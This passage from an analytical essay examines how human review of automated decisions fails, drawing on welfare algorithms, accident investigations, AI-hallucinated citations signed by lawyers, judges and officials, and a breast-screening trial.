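The error rates quoted for MiDAS come from different sets of cases. The 93% comes from a state review of some of the findings and, according to the Associated Press (2017), applies to determinations made by the computer. The 44% that Crootof and colleagues report covers findings in which a person took part. A third figure comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which gives interim results for another batch of about 28,000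 cases that may have included both automatic findings and findings involving staff. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) presents a fourth figure as an error rate, but that figure describes appeals.

| Figure | Cases it describes |
|---|---|
| 93% wrong | A reviewed portion of the findings that the computer made alone |
| 44% wrong | Findings in which staff took part |
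| 47.5% reversed | Findings from 2013–2015 that the agency had rechecked by May 2017 that year |
| 92% not upheld | Findings that claimants appealed |

The 44% is the share of final accusations that were wrong, not the share of errors that staff missed, so it does not prove that staff approved the flags without checking them. Suppose MiDAS flagged 1,000 people, 930 of them wrongly, and staff kept all 70 correct accusations and 55 of the wrong ones. Then 44% of the remaining accusations would be wrong, although staff had caught 94% of the errors. Or staff may have handled a different mix of cases, in which 44% of the flags were wrong from the start, and caught none of the errors. To distinguish between these possibilities, the state would have to publish how many flags staff rejected.

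Either way, the review was inadequate. An official whose fraud accusations are wrong 44% of the time is not applying a reasonable standard of proof, even if a colleague has already dismissed many weaker accusations.

Appeals did little to make up for this. The state auditor found that the agency often failed to explain its accusations properly (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016), and people who don't know about an accusation can't contest it in time. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015. A representative of claimants told the station that some brought their documents to hearings and learned on arrival that their case had been dismissed (FOX 17, *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, 2016).

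Judges upheld only 8% of the appealed MiDAS fraud findings. As with the insurers' denials, appealed cases may not be typical, but an agency that loses so often has good reason to examine the rest. In autumn 2015, about two years after MiDAS began making fraud findings, Michigan's unemployment agency said employees would start double-checking them.

### Simple rules that outsiders couldn't see

Oversight can fail even when the calculation is simple. Robodebt's central calculation was a division that a recipient could have checked with a calculator, and the one alleged in Michigan was just as simple. Australian recipients couldn't check Robodebt's calculation because their debt notices didn't explain it. Their lawyers couldn't easily find earlier rulings against it, and the Ombudsman didn't get a truthful account of the legal advice. The common explanation for failures of oversight, that the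 algorithm was too complex to understand, may apply to the Dutch model, which gave its indicators different weights over time.

A technical explanation of the software would have helped in Australia mainly by exposing the averaging. It would not have helped a Dutch parent whose judge accepted the all-or-nothing rule. It also would not have given Polish counsellors a reason to override a profile, since they already distrusted the program and would have had to justify the change in writing.

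### Agencies that never had an inquiry

Commissions and parliaments investigate programs that have already done serious harm. Their reports can show that an official ignored a lawyer's warning, but not how often such warnings succeed, because an agency that drops a bad proposal after its lawyers object may leave no record except an email. If five departments had considered income averaging and four had abandoned it on legal advice, only the fifth would have faced an inquiry, and the inquiry's report would have made legal advice look ineffective.

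Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The 2014 advice in Australia stands out because a court later agreed with it, but officials receive many cautious legal opinions about programs that turn out to be lawful. The Commission's case is strongest where it doesn't depend on hindsight, such as when officials concealed the advice from someone who had asked for it.

Even the manual reviews that Robodebt replaced are hard to judge, because nobody has published how often they reached the correct result. Staff carried out about 20,000 a year and had the right procedure for finding out what someone had earned, and the reviews did not lead to a royal commission.

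## Accident investigations of people supervising fast machines

Accident investigators often study events that lasted seconds, whereas welfare inquiries reconstruct decisions that took years. Flight recorders, car sensors and trading logs record when each event happened, so investigators can compare how long a supervisor had with how long it takes to notice a problem, understand it and act. A supervisor who has less time than that cannot intervene in time, whatever the organisation calls the job. In the four cases below, though, people lacked usable information at least as often as they lacked time.

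### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later, over the Atlantic, ice disrupted its speed sensors. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots were supervising the autopilot. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected and one of the co-pilots took the controls.

According to the final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up too far, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds. The safety model behind the warning depends on pilots responding within a few seconds. Neither co-pilot mentioned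 the warning, and the one flying kept pulling the nose up.

The captain returned at about 2:11:42, when the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. By about 2:12, only an exceptionally determined crew that understood the situation might have regained control. The recording ended at 2:14:28, and nobody survived.

The pilots noticed at once that something was wrong, but never worked out what. The cockpit displayed no message that the speed readings were unreliable. One message showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led them to think they were flying too fast. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The stall warning was confusing too, because it stopped when the speed readings became invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted, so the right action seemed to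 bring back the alarm.

All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, but that exercise didn't include the many fault messages they saw that night. They had practised stalls at low altitude, knowing the stalls were coming. As Bainbridge had warned, they had to take over just when the task became unusually difficult, and they had little experience of flying by hand at high altitude.

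### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery.

The crew were in the loop, as they made the remaining decision and launched the missile. They had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Cove puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes, but that includes the missile's flight.

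The battery's crew had little to check the classification against. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because its transponder had lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

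Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. The army had also trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence also criticised the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have.

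The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). Much less is public about what the Patriot crew saw in this incident. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, covered both incidents in an unclassified summary. It described the Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

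With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate classifier can produce a dangerous share of false alarms. If it mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 flights. If nine real missiles also appeared on the screens, almost a third of the "missiles" shown would be friendly aircraft. An operator trained to trust the system would have no reason to expect this.

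The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, although it judged the Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. More control would have helped prevent the Tornado's loss only if the Patriot crew had also received better information. An American investigation found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

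### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel was "on the loop", meaning their job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video from a camera facing the operator.

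| Seconds before impact | What the software concluded or did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected a vehicle outside the car's path | Was looking down |
| 5.2 | Changed this to an unknown, stationary object | Was looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between a vehicle and an unknown object | Was looking down |
| 2.6 | Changed to a bicycle, soon predicted to stay in the next lane | Was looking down |
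| 1.5 | Changed to an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it | Was looking down |
| 1.2 | Changed to a bicycle directly ahead, and held back emergency braking | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the steering wheel |

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object and couldn't predict her path. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

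Uber's engineers had programmed the software to hold back braking for one second after detecting an emergency, partly to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently and partly to let the operator take over. But the car didn't alert the operator until that second had passed, when it was about 12 feet from the woman. Stopping from 44 miles an hour would have taken about 2.1 seconds, so nobody could have prevented the crash by responding to the alert.

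The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone, had about one second after looking up. Whether a person in that seat was on the loop or out of it depended on whether they watched the road or waited for the car to raise an alarm.

The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, one glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. Uber could have seen this habit in its camera recordings, but supervisors rarely reviewed them. About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second operator in each car. A tablet had made it easier to record events, so the company had one person both watch the road and record events, which sometimes meant looking away from the road to use the tablet.

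Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the results suggest that Uber had removed a safeguard that could have braked when the operator didn't.

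The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

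The fatal Uber crash only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because the operator could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber had given one person a long, repetitive watching task and rarely checked how they did it. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two operators in each car and installed a camera system that alerts the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds.

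### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, creating an order worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial conduct regulator, describes the incident.

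The trader did check the order, but looked at only one of the fields that showed its value. The software normally calculated the figure in that field by multiplying the number of units by a market price. Because the price feed was down, the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader saw the expected figure and continued. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

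At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the regulator responsible for the soundness of banks, counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader dismissed all the others with one click. The warning about the size of the whole basket showed no figure because of the missing price data. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of orders, and the trader clicked "OK" in a final box to confirm the remaining $196 billion.

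Up to that point the trader was in the loop, and the software would have waited. Reading all 711 warnings at two seconds each would have taken almost 24 minutes, but the total in the final box, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, would have taken only a moment to read. The trader had the time and information needed to catch the error, but had just seen a false confirmation and a long list of warnings that the software allowed anyone to skip.

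Once the orders began to execute at 08:56:40, the trader was on the loop. Citigroup's algorithm split them into small pieces to sell over the day, which left time to intervene. At 09:07 the trader looked at a separate risk display, saw a large and growing position in European shares, and realised something was wrong. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order, which stopped at 09:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and several European indices had briefly fallen. The mistake cost the bank $48 million.

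| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the start of execution until the trader noticed a problem | About 10 minutes |
| From noticing it to cancelling the order | About 3½ minutes |
| Total | 13 minutes 50 seconds |

Other staff were supposed to be watching. The staff who normally monitored such orders were on leave and had passed the work to a team that usually dealt with outside clients. That team didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. It called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling, but didn't at first connect the fall to a Citigroup order. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 notices that the system had suspended an order. That team emailed the first team at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

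Automatic limits did more to contain the error than the monitoring teams did. Besides the hard blocks, controls in the trading system suspended $163 billion of orders after execution began. A limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the error completely. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the bank added one in London 11 days after the incident. The two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly raised concerns about the bank's trading controls since 2018.

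### Time available and time needed

| Situation | Person's formal position | Time available | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447, before the continuous stall warning | On the loop, then flying by hand | 46 seconds | Seconds to lower the nose, once the crew understood the problem |
| Patriot crew and the Tornado | In the loop | About 1 minute | Unknown without better identification data |
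| Tempe, watching the road | On the loop | 2 to 4 seconds to begin responding | Probably less, for an attentive driver |
| Tempe, waiting for the alert | On the loop | 0.2 seconds | About 2.1 seconds for braking alone |
| Citigroup, approving the order | In the loop | No limit | A moment to read the total |
| Citigroup, during execution | On the loop | Hours, but with losses growing | About 14 minutes in practice |

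Only the person waiting for the alert in Tempe was unable to intervene purely because events moved too fast. An organisation could find this problem before an accident by measuring how long its supervisors take to respond to an unexpected fault and comparing that with how long the fault takes to cause harm. The timing would have to start when the fault occurs, not when the alarm sounds, and supervisors shouldn't know the test is coming.

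More time would not necessarily have helped in the other cases. The Patriot crew could have spent another minute looking at the same wrong symbol, and Air France's pilots grew more confused as the alarms continued. Citigroup's trader recovered after looking at a different display, which didn't repeat the earlier mistake. A supervisor who has to judge a machine by its own output may be out of the loop even with plenty of time.

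### Driver assistance and remote supervision

Ordinary drivers do a job similar to the Uber operator's when they use driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. The system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. The NTSB cited inattention and over-reliance on automation in fatal and non-fatal crashes from 2016 and 2018. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed a larger investigation of Autopilot. In 59 of the 109 crashes for which it had enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. The figures cover only crashes, so they don't show how often drivers prevented one by stepping in.

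Operators of driverless taxis employ people who can help from a distance. Like any other supervisor, a remote one has to notice a problem, understand it and act, but also has to wait for video to arrive and for instructions to reach the car. In a situation like the one in Tempe, where the software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, a person called in at that moment could not have prevented the crash.

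In San Francisco in October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. After it first stopped, a remote supervisor would have had only seconds to work out that she was under the taxi and order it to stay still.

Companies can avoid this problem by giving remote staff only the decisions that can wait. In February 2026 a Waymo executive told a US Senate committee that the company's remote workers give its cars guidance but don't drive them. A car that has stopped at a confusing road closure can wait for a worker's answer, but when a child runs into the road, the car has to respond without one. A regulator who hears that humans supervise a fleet would need to ask which decisions can wait for them.

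### How airlines keep supervision substantive

Airline pilots spend much of their time monitoring automation, yet serious accidents are rare. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. This record shows that people can share control with highly automated machines without frequent disasters. It doesn't measure how well pilots supervise, because much of the safety comes from reliable engines, air traffic control and the automation itself.

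Other crews had also lost their speed readings in cruise before Air France 447. The BEA found that none of the crews it studied had performed the prescribed emergency manoeuvre, and that almost all who heard a stall warning had considered it irrelevant. They still landed, and could tell investigators what they had thought. Their survival is good evidence that crews could manage the failure, but weaker evidence that they did so by understanding it. On Air France 447, the speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds at first, so a crew that kept the aircraft steady might have survived without fully diagnosing the failure.

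Airlines also divide the work between two pilots, one flying while the other monitors the flight and deals with faults. Uber's operator worked alone, so nobody else was there to notice the phone. On Air France 447, the second pilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The arrangement failed because neither pilot explained what he was trying to do and neither could easily see how the other was moving the sidestick. A second person is most useful when both know who is doing what and say what they intend.

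Since the Air France accident, American regulators have begun requiring airline pilots to practise recovering from a full stall in a simulator, and European regulators have begun requiring training in recovering from unusual attitudes. Pilots also face regular checks, unlike most caseworkers and traders. But the Air France crew had trained recently too, so recent training is not enough unless the exercise resembles the real failure, including the surprise.

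Pilots can also report mistakes that hurt nobody. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and pilots who use it can avoid some penalties for unintentional violations. The BEA noted that regular information about incidents helps crews connect an unfamiliar fault with the right procedure. Such reports also record some cases that accident investigations miss, in which a person noticed the problem in time.

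## Errors found in AI-drafted work signed by lawyers, officials and executives

If a lawyer signs a brief citing a case that doesn't exist, the lawyer either failed to verify the citation or knew it was false. Anyone with a legal database can look for the case, whereas accident investigators need flight recorders and trading logs to work out what a supervisor checked. Language models sometimes invent cases because they write by predicting plausible text, which can include names of cases that don't exist.

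### Court filings

The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of rulings involving AI hallucinations. *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 rulings worldwide in May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. That is an increase of about five a day, though some of the additions may be older rulings. People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases and lawyers for 587. Cases involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by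 mid-October 2026. More lawyers now use AI and more opponents know what to look for, so the rise doesn't prove that lawyers have become less careful.

The penalties are usually small. In cases where American lawyers faced a monetary penalty, the median was $3,000, and about a fifth of all the lawyers' cases led to a professional sanction. If judges and opponents catch one false citation in ten, a $3,000 penalty costs a lawyer an average of $300 per false citation, roughly an hour's fee. By the break-even formula, that gives the lawyer little reason to spend an afternoon checking. Damage to a lawyer's reputation is probably a stronger deterrent.

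Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a brief filed in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. Richard Rollo, the lawyer who signed it, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and used an AI search tool to help draft and shorten the brief. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the citations himself. In January 2026 the other side told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations. The next day Rollo filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. She did not penalize the firm, which required experienced lawyers to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

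The correction reflects worse on the review than the original brief does. By then Rollo knew that the brief misrepresented the cases, and fixing it properly meant reading them against the argument. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the judge called it a coverup when lawyers deleted fake cases but left in the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support.

### Orders signed by federal judges

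In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had drafted with AI. The orders misquoted state law, named people who had no part in the case and attributed fake quotes to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Both judges had signed their orders, The Washington Times (2025) reports.

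In New Jersey, a law school intern used ChatGPT to research a securities case for Judge Julien Neals. Neals (2025) wrote that the intern told nobody and broke a chambers policy against AI. Defence lawyers pointed out the errors in the decision three weeks after it appeared. In Mississippi, a clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary order in a dispute over a state law restricting diversity programmes. Lawyers for the state asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order within three days. In October 2026 an appeals court vacated a further injunction by Wingate in the same dispute and gave the case to another judge. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that his orders had also cited invented quotations and a nonexistent case.

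Wingate (2025) and Neals explained their 2025 errors in nearly the same words, each writing that an early draft had gone onto the public docket without the several levels of review his chambers normally required. If so, the reviewers never had a chance to catch the errors. But nothing in either chambers stopped an unreviewed draft from going out as a signed order, and the parties couldn't tell from the order that review had been skipped.

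Neals has since put his ban on AI in writing. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently and attach a printout of each cited case from a legal database. The printouts should expose invented cases, which the database won't contain, but someone has to read them to catch a real case that doesn't support the argument.

### A consulting report

In July 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. In a letter that September, Deloitte (2025) said its staff had used AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of Deanna Amato's court challenge to Robodebt and to complete and format citations. The report's faulty references included an article attributed to Terry Carney, the tribunal member who had ruled against Robodebt's averaging.

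An email from the department's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, shows that a welfare academic noticed the errors and contacted a journalist. Deloitte then reviewed the report again and found more errors. It refunded over A$97,000 of the roughly A$440,000 contract, according to CFO Dive. The department said the substance of the report still stood.

Deloitte has given two accounts of its checking. In its September letter, it said staff reviewed the AI's output and corrected some errors but not all. In October its chief executive apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte letter to the department). The first account describes reviewers who missed many errors and the second a review that staff didn't carry out properly, though both could be partly true.

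Deloitte also cited fake studies under real researchers' names in a health report for a Canadian province, according to Paoli (2025) in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. In June 2026 its competitor KPMG withdrew a report on AI after several organisations objected that the report's claims about them were untrue. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, names the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service among them. The organisations could easily spot the errors because they knew what they had and hadn't done.

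### A police briefing

In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham, England, advised Aston Villa football club to give no tickets to fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli team. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. After public criticism, the group asked the police for a written report that would support "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". A senior officer prepared a report that described a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place, and the force's leaders approved it.

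An officer or staff member told inspectors that the invented match came from a search with Microsoft's Copilot. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, which would normally have validated it. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force had not used AI, then admitted in a letter that it had (Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*).

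The match did not cause the original ban, because the ban came eight days before the report. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that Copilot also supplied some of the key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. Senior officers repeated these claims to the safety group and to Parliament. The committee concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence".

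In August 2026 the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), announced that it was investigating Guildford, who had left the force, along with three officers and a staff member. IOPC (2026) alleges that the staff member took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, that a senior officer failed to ensure the report was accurate, and that Guildford may have failed to scrutinise it. The IOPC has not yet ruled on these allegations.

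### Government reports with disputed origins

It isn't always clear that AI caused a false citation. An Australian minister published a report on age-checking technology to support a ban on social media for under-16s. The Guardian found faults in six of its citations, according to Týden.cz's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026). The organisation that wrote the report first denied using AI. It later admitted using ChatGPT to rework some paragraphs, but denied that it had produced the citations. Some of the links led to articles that don't exist, so nobody can have followed them before publication, whether or not AI wrote the citations.

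Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the US health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on nonexistent citations, which appeared where the law required evidence.

### Drafting regulations and laws with AI

A flawed regulation can bind millions of people until an agency or a court removes it. In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation presented a plan to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. According to ProPublica, the presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished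 aviation rule.

The presenter expected staff to catch the AI's errors. One employee took this to mean that their job would be "to proofread this machine product". Proofreading would not be enough, because a reviewer also has to know what the rule should contain. In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule but lacked the regulatory text. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. In Naito's terms, it planned to produce more drafts while its capacity to review them was shrinking.

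*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) argues that agencies should use AI only as fast as their staff can check it, and not at all where checking would take as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can read one court decision and judge whether the AI described it correctly. Confirming that a rule is consistent with all relevant decisions is much harder, because the lawyer would have to search for any decisions the AI left out. The same problem arises when AI summarises thousands of public comments on a proposed rule. The essay suggests testing the software on old comments that staff have already analysed.

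In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT. Ramiro Rosário, a councillor, had given ChatGPT a 49-word prompt asking for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. He submitted the result unchanged, without telling his colleagues where it came from, and revealed its origin only after it had become law. The other members of the 36-person council therefore didn't know that they should check the text differently. The ordinance was short and they may well have read it, so the vote doesn't prove that review failed.

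### Why senior signatories are exposed

Senior people sign long documents and have little time to read them. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* describes an experiment by Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, who had AI draft findings of fact that ran to 130 pages when he wrote them himself. At two minutes a page, reading a ruling of that length takes more than four hours, and checking it against the evidence takes far longer. The experiment suggested that using AI can save time even with fact-checking, but a busy judge can save more by skipping the fact-checking.

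Signatories therefore rely on whoever prepared the document. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models this choice for people reading academic papers. A reader gains V from using a correct paper, loses D from using a wrong one and pays *c* to check. If the author is right with probability ρ, checking is worthwhile when

c/V ≤ ρ < 1 − c/D.

Below this range the reader ignores the paper, and above it the reader trusts the paper without checking. Suppose V is 100 and D is 200. If the burden of a check is 10, the reader checks authors who are right between 10% and 95% of the time. If the burden is 40, the range shrinks to between 40% and 80%, so the reader trusts an author who is right 90% of the time without checking. When AI makes writing easier, readers have to divide the same attention among more papers, which raises the burden of checking each one. They then trust established authors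 without checking and ignore unknown ones. The opposite happens if AI makes checking easier faster than it makes writing easier.

An executive may trust an assistant who has always written careful drafts. If the assistant now pastes in text from a chatbot, the executive is relying on an outdated error rate, as Lijo's AI reviewer did. Neals didn't know that his intern had used ChatGPT. Rollo knew that AI had been used on the brief, but relied on two colleagues to check it. A ban on AI may make this worse if it leads staff to hide what they use.

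Checking a few citations at random is a quick way to catch such errors, but none of these signatories appears to have done it before signing. If 5 of 100 citations are false, someone who checks 10 at random has a 42% chance of finding at least one of the false ones, and someone who checks 30 has an 84% chance. Finding one invented source is enough reason to send the whole document back.

### When nobody in the chain has read it

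Ministers and executives were signing their staff's work without reading it long before AI. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had formal authority and their staff had much of the real authority. Except in the case of the robo-signers, this worked tolerably well, because the person who wrote a briefing usually had to read the sources first. The minister could ask that person which figures were uncertain, and the writer's career suffered if the briefing was wrong.

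If an assistant generates a briefing with AI and forwards it unread, the minister's signature no longer reflects anyone's judgement. Nobody can say why the briefing leaves out an objection, because nobody decided to leave it out. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, says, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." The essay on federal rulemaking that quotes Dooling also argues against alarm, because managers have always delegated to fallible subordinates and can supervise AI through clear instructions and attentive review. That comparison holds only if someone does the review, and in a long chain of approval each person may assume that somebody else has done it.

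Asking someone to explain a document is one way to test whether they understand it. STOC 2027, a conference in theoretical computer science, requires one author per paper to explain the work on video.

A video in which an author explains a proof can expose someone who has never read it. It is less likely to expose someone who has learned a convincing explanation of a wrong proof, and reviewers need time to watch it. Ministers could do something similar with less effort by asking whoever submits a briefing to explain its main argument and answer a question about it. This would show whether anyone who handled the briefing had read it, though it would not verify every citation.

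### Errors that leave no trace

The known cases overrepresent the errors that are easiest to find. A fixture list was enough to show that the West Ham match never took place. The same police report gave the number of officers on duty during the Amsterdam disorder as 5,000, and inspectors had to interview Dutch commanders to learn that it was 1,200. In *Leiske*, the cited cases were real but wrongly described, so a search for their names would not have revealed the errors. Omissions, such as those in AI-written clinical notes, are even harder to detect.

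The number of known cases is therefore a minimum. Charlotin's database covers only rulings in which a court discussed the problem, and it leaves out false citations that nobody challenged. The minimum is approximate, since some entries concern AI use that a court suspected but did not confirm. If newer models stop inventing cases but still misread real ones, fewer lawyers will get caught, even if they check no more than before.

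These cases also do not show how often signatories catch errors, because a partner who finds a fake citation in a draft deletes it and no court hears about it. Deloitte's reviewers corrected some of the AI's mistakes, but the firm has not published how many.

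## Trials of ways to make review work

A remedy for nominal review works if it helps reviewers catch a larger share of the machine's errors without leading them to reverse more correct decisions. Plausibility is a poor guide to whether a remedy will work. The heart-sound experiment, for example, found no benefit from the plausible idea of asking people to record an answer before they saw the machine's advice.

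### Fewer and better-chosen reviews

The best evidence comes from breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, because each misses cancers that the other finds. Nearly all mammograms are normal, so most of this work confirms that there is no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

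*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which screening software randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the image without the marks. In the riskiest 1% of cases, they were told to call the woman back for more tests unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

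If one reader checks nine in ten examinations and two readers check the rest, each woman needs an average of 1.1 readings instead of 2, or 45% fewer. The actual reduction was 44.3% in the interim results and 44.2% in the full results, published in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
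|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | About 82 | About 93 |

The last row comes from the rates in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. If those later cancers are counted as missed, radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it.

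Some of the extra detections may not have helped patients. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings, and that difference could be due to chance. Some of the other extra cancers would have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade early cancers most likely to be harmless, which is reassuring. But as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have harmed the patient).

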